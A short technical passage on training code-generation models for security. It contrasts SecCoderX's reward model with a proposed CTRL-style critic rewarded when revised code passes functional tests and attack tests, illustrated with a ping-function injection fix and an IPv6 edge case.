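SecCoderX's reward model partly acts as a safety critic, since it writes an analysis of possible weaknesses before each verdict. But the generator never receives that analysis, and the reward model was trained to give correct verdicts rather than useful advice. CTRL's method could be used to train a critic to give useful advice, by rewarding it only if the revised code passed both the functional tests and a set of attacks, such as the paired tests in CWEval. A critique that led the generator to fix the ping function's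 injection vulnerability would then score higher than one that missed it. If the tests included a valid IPv6 address, a critique that led to a fix rejecting such addresses would receive no reward.
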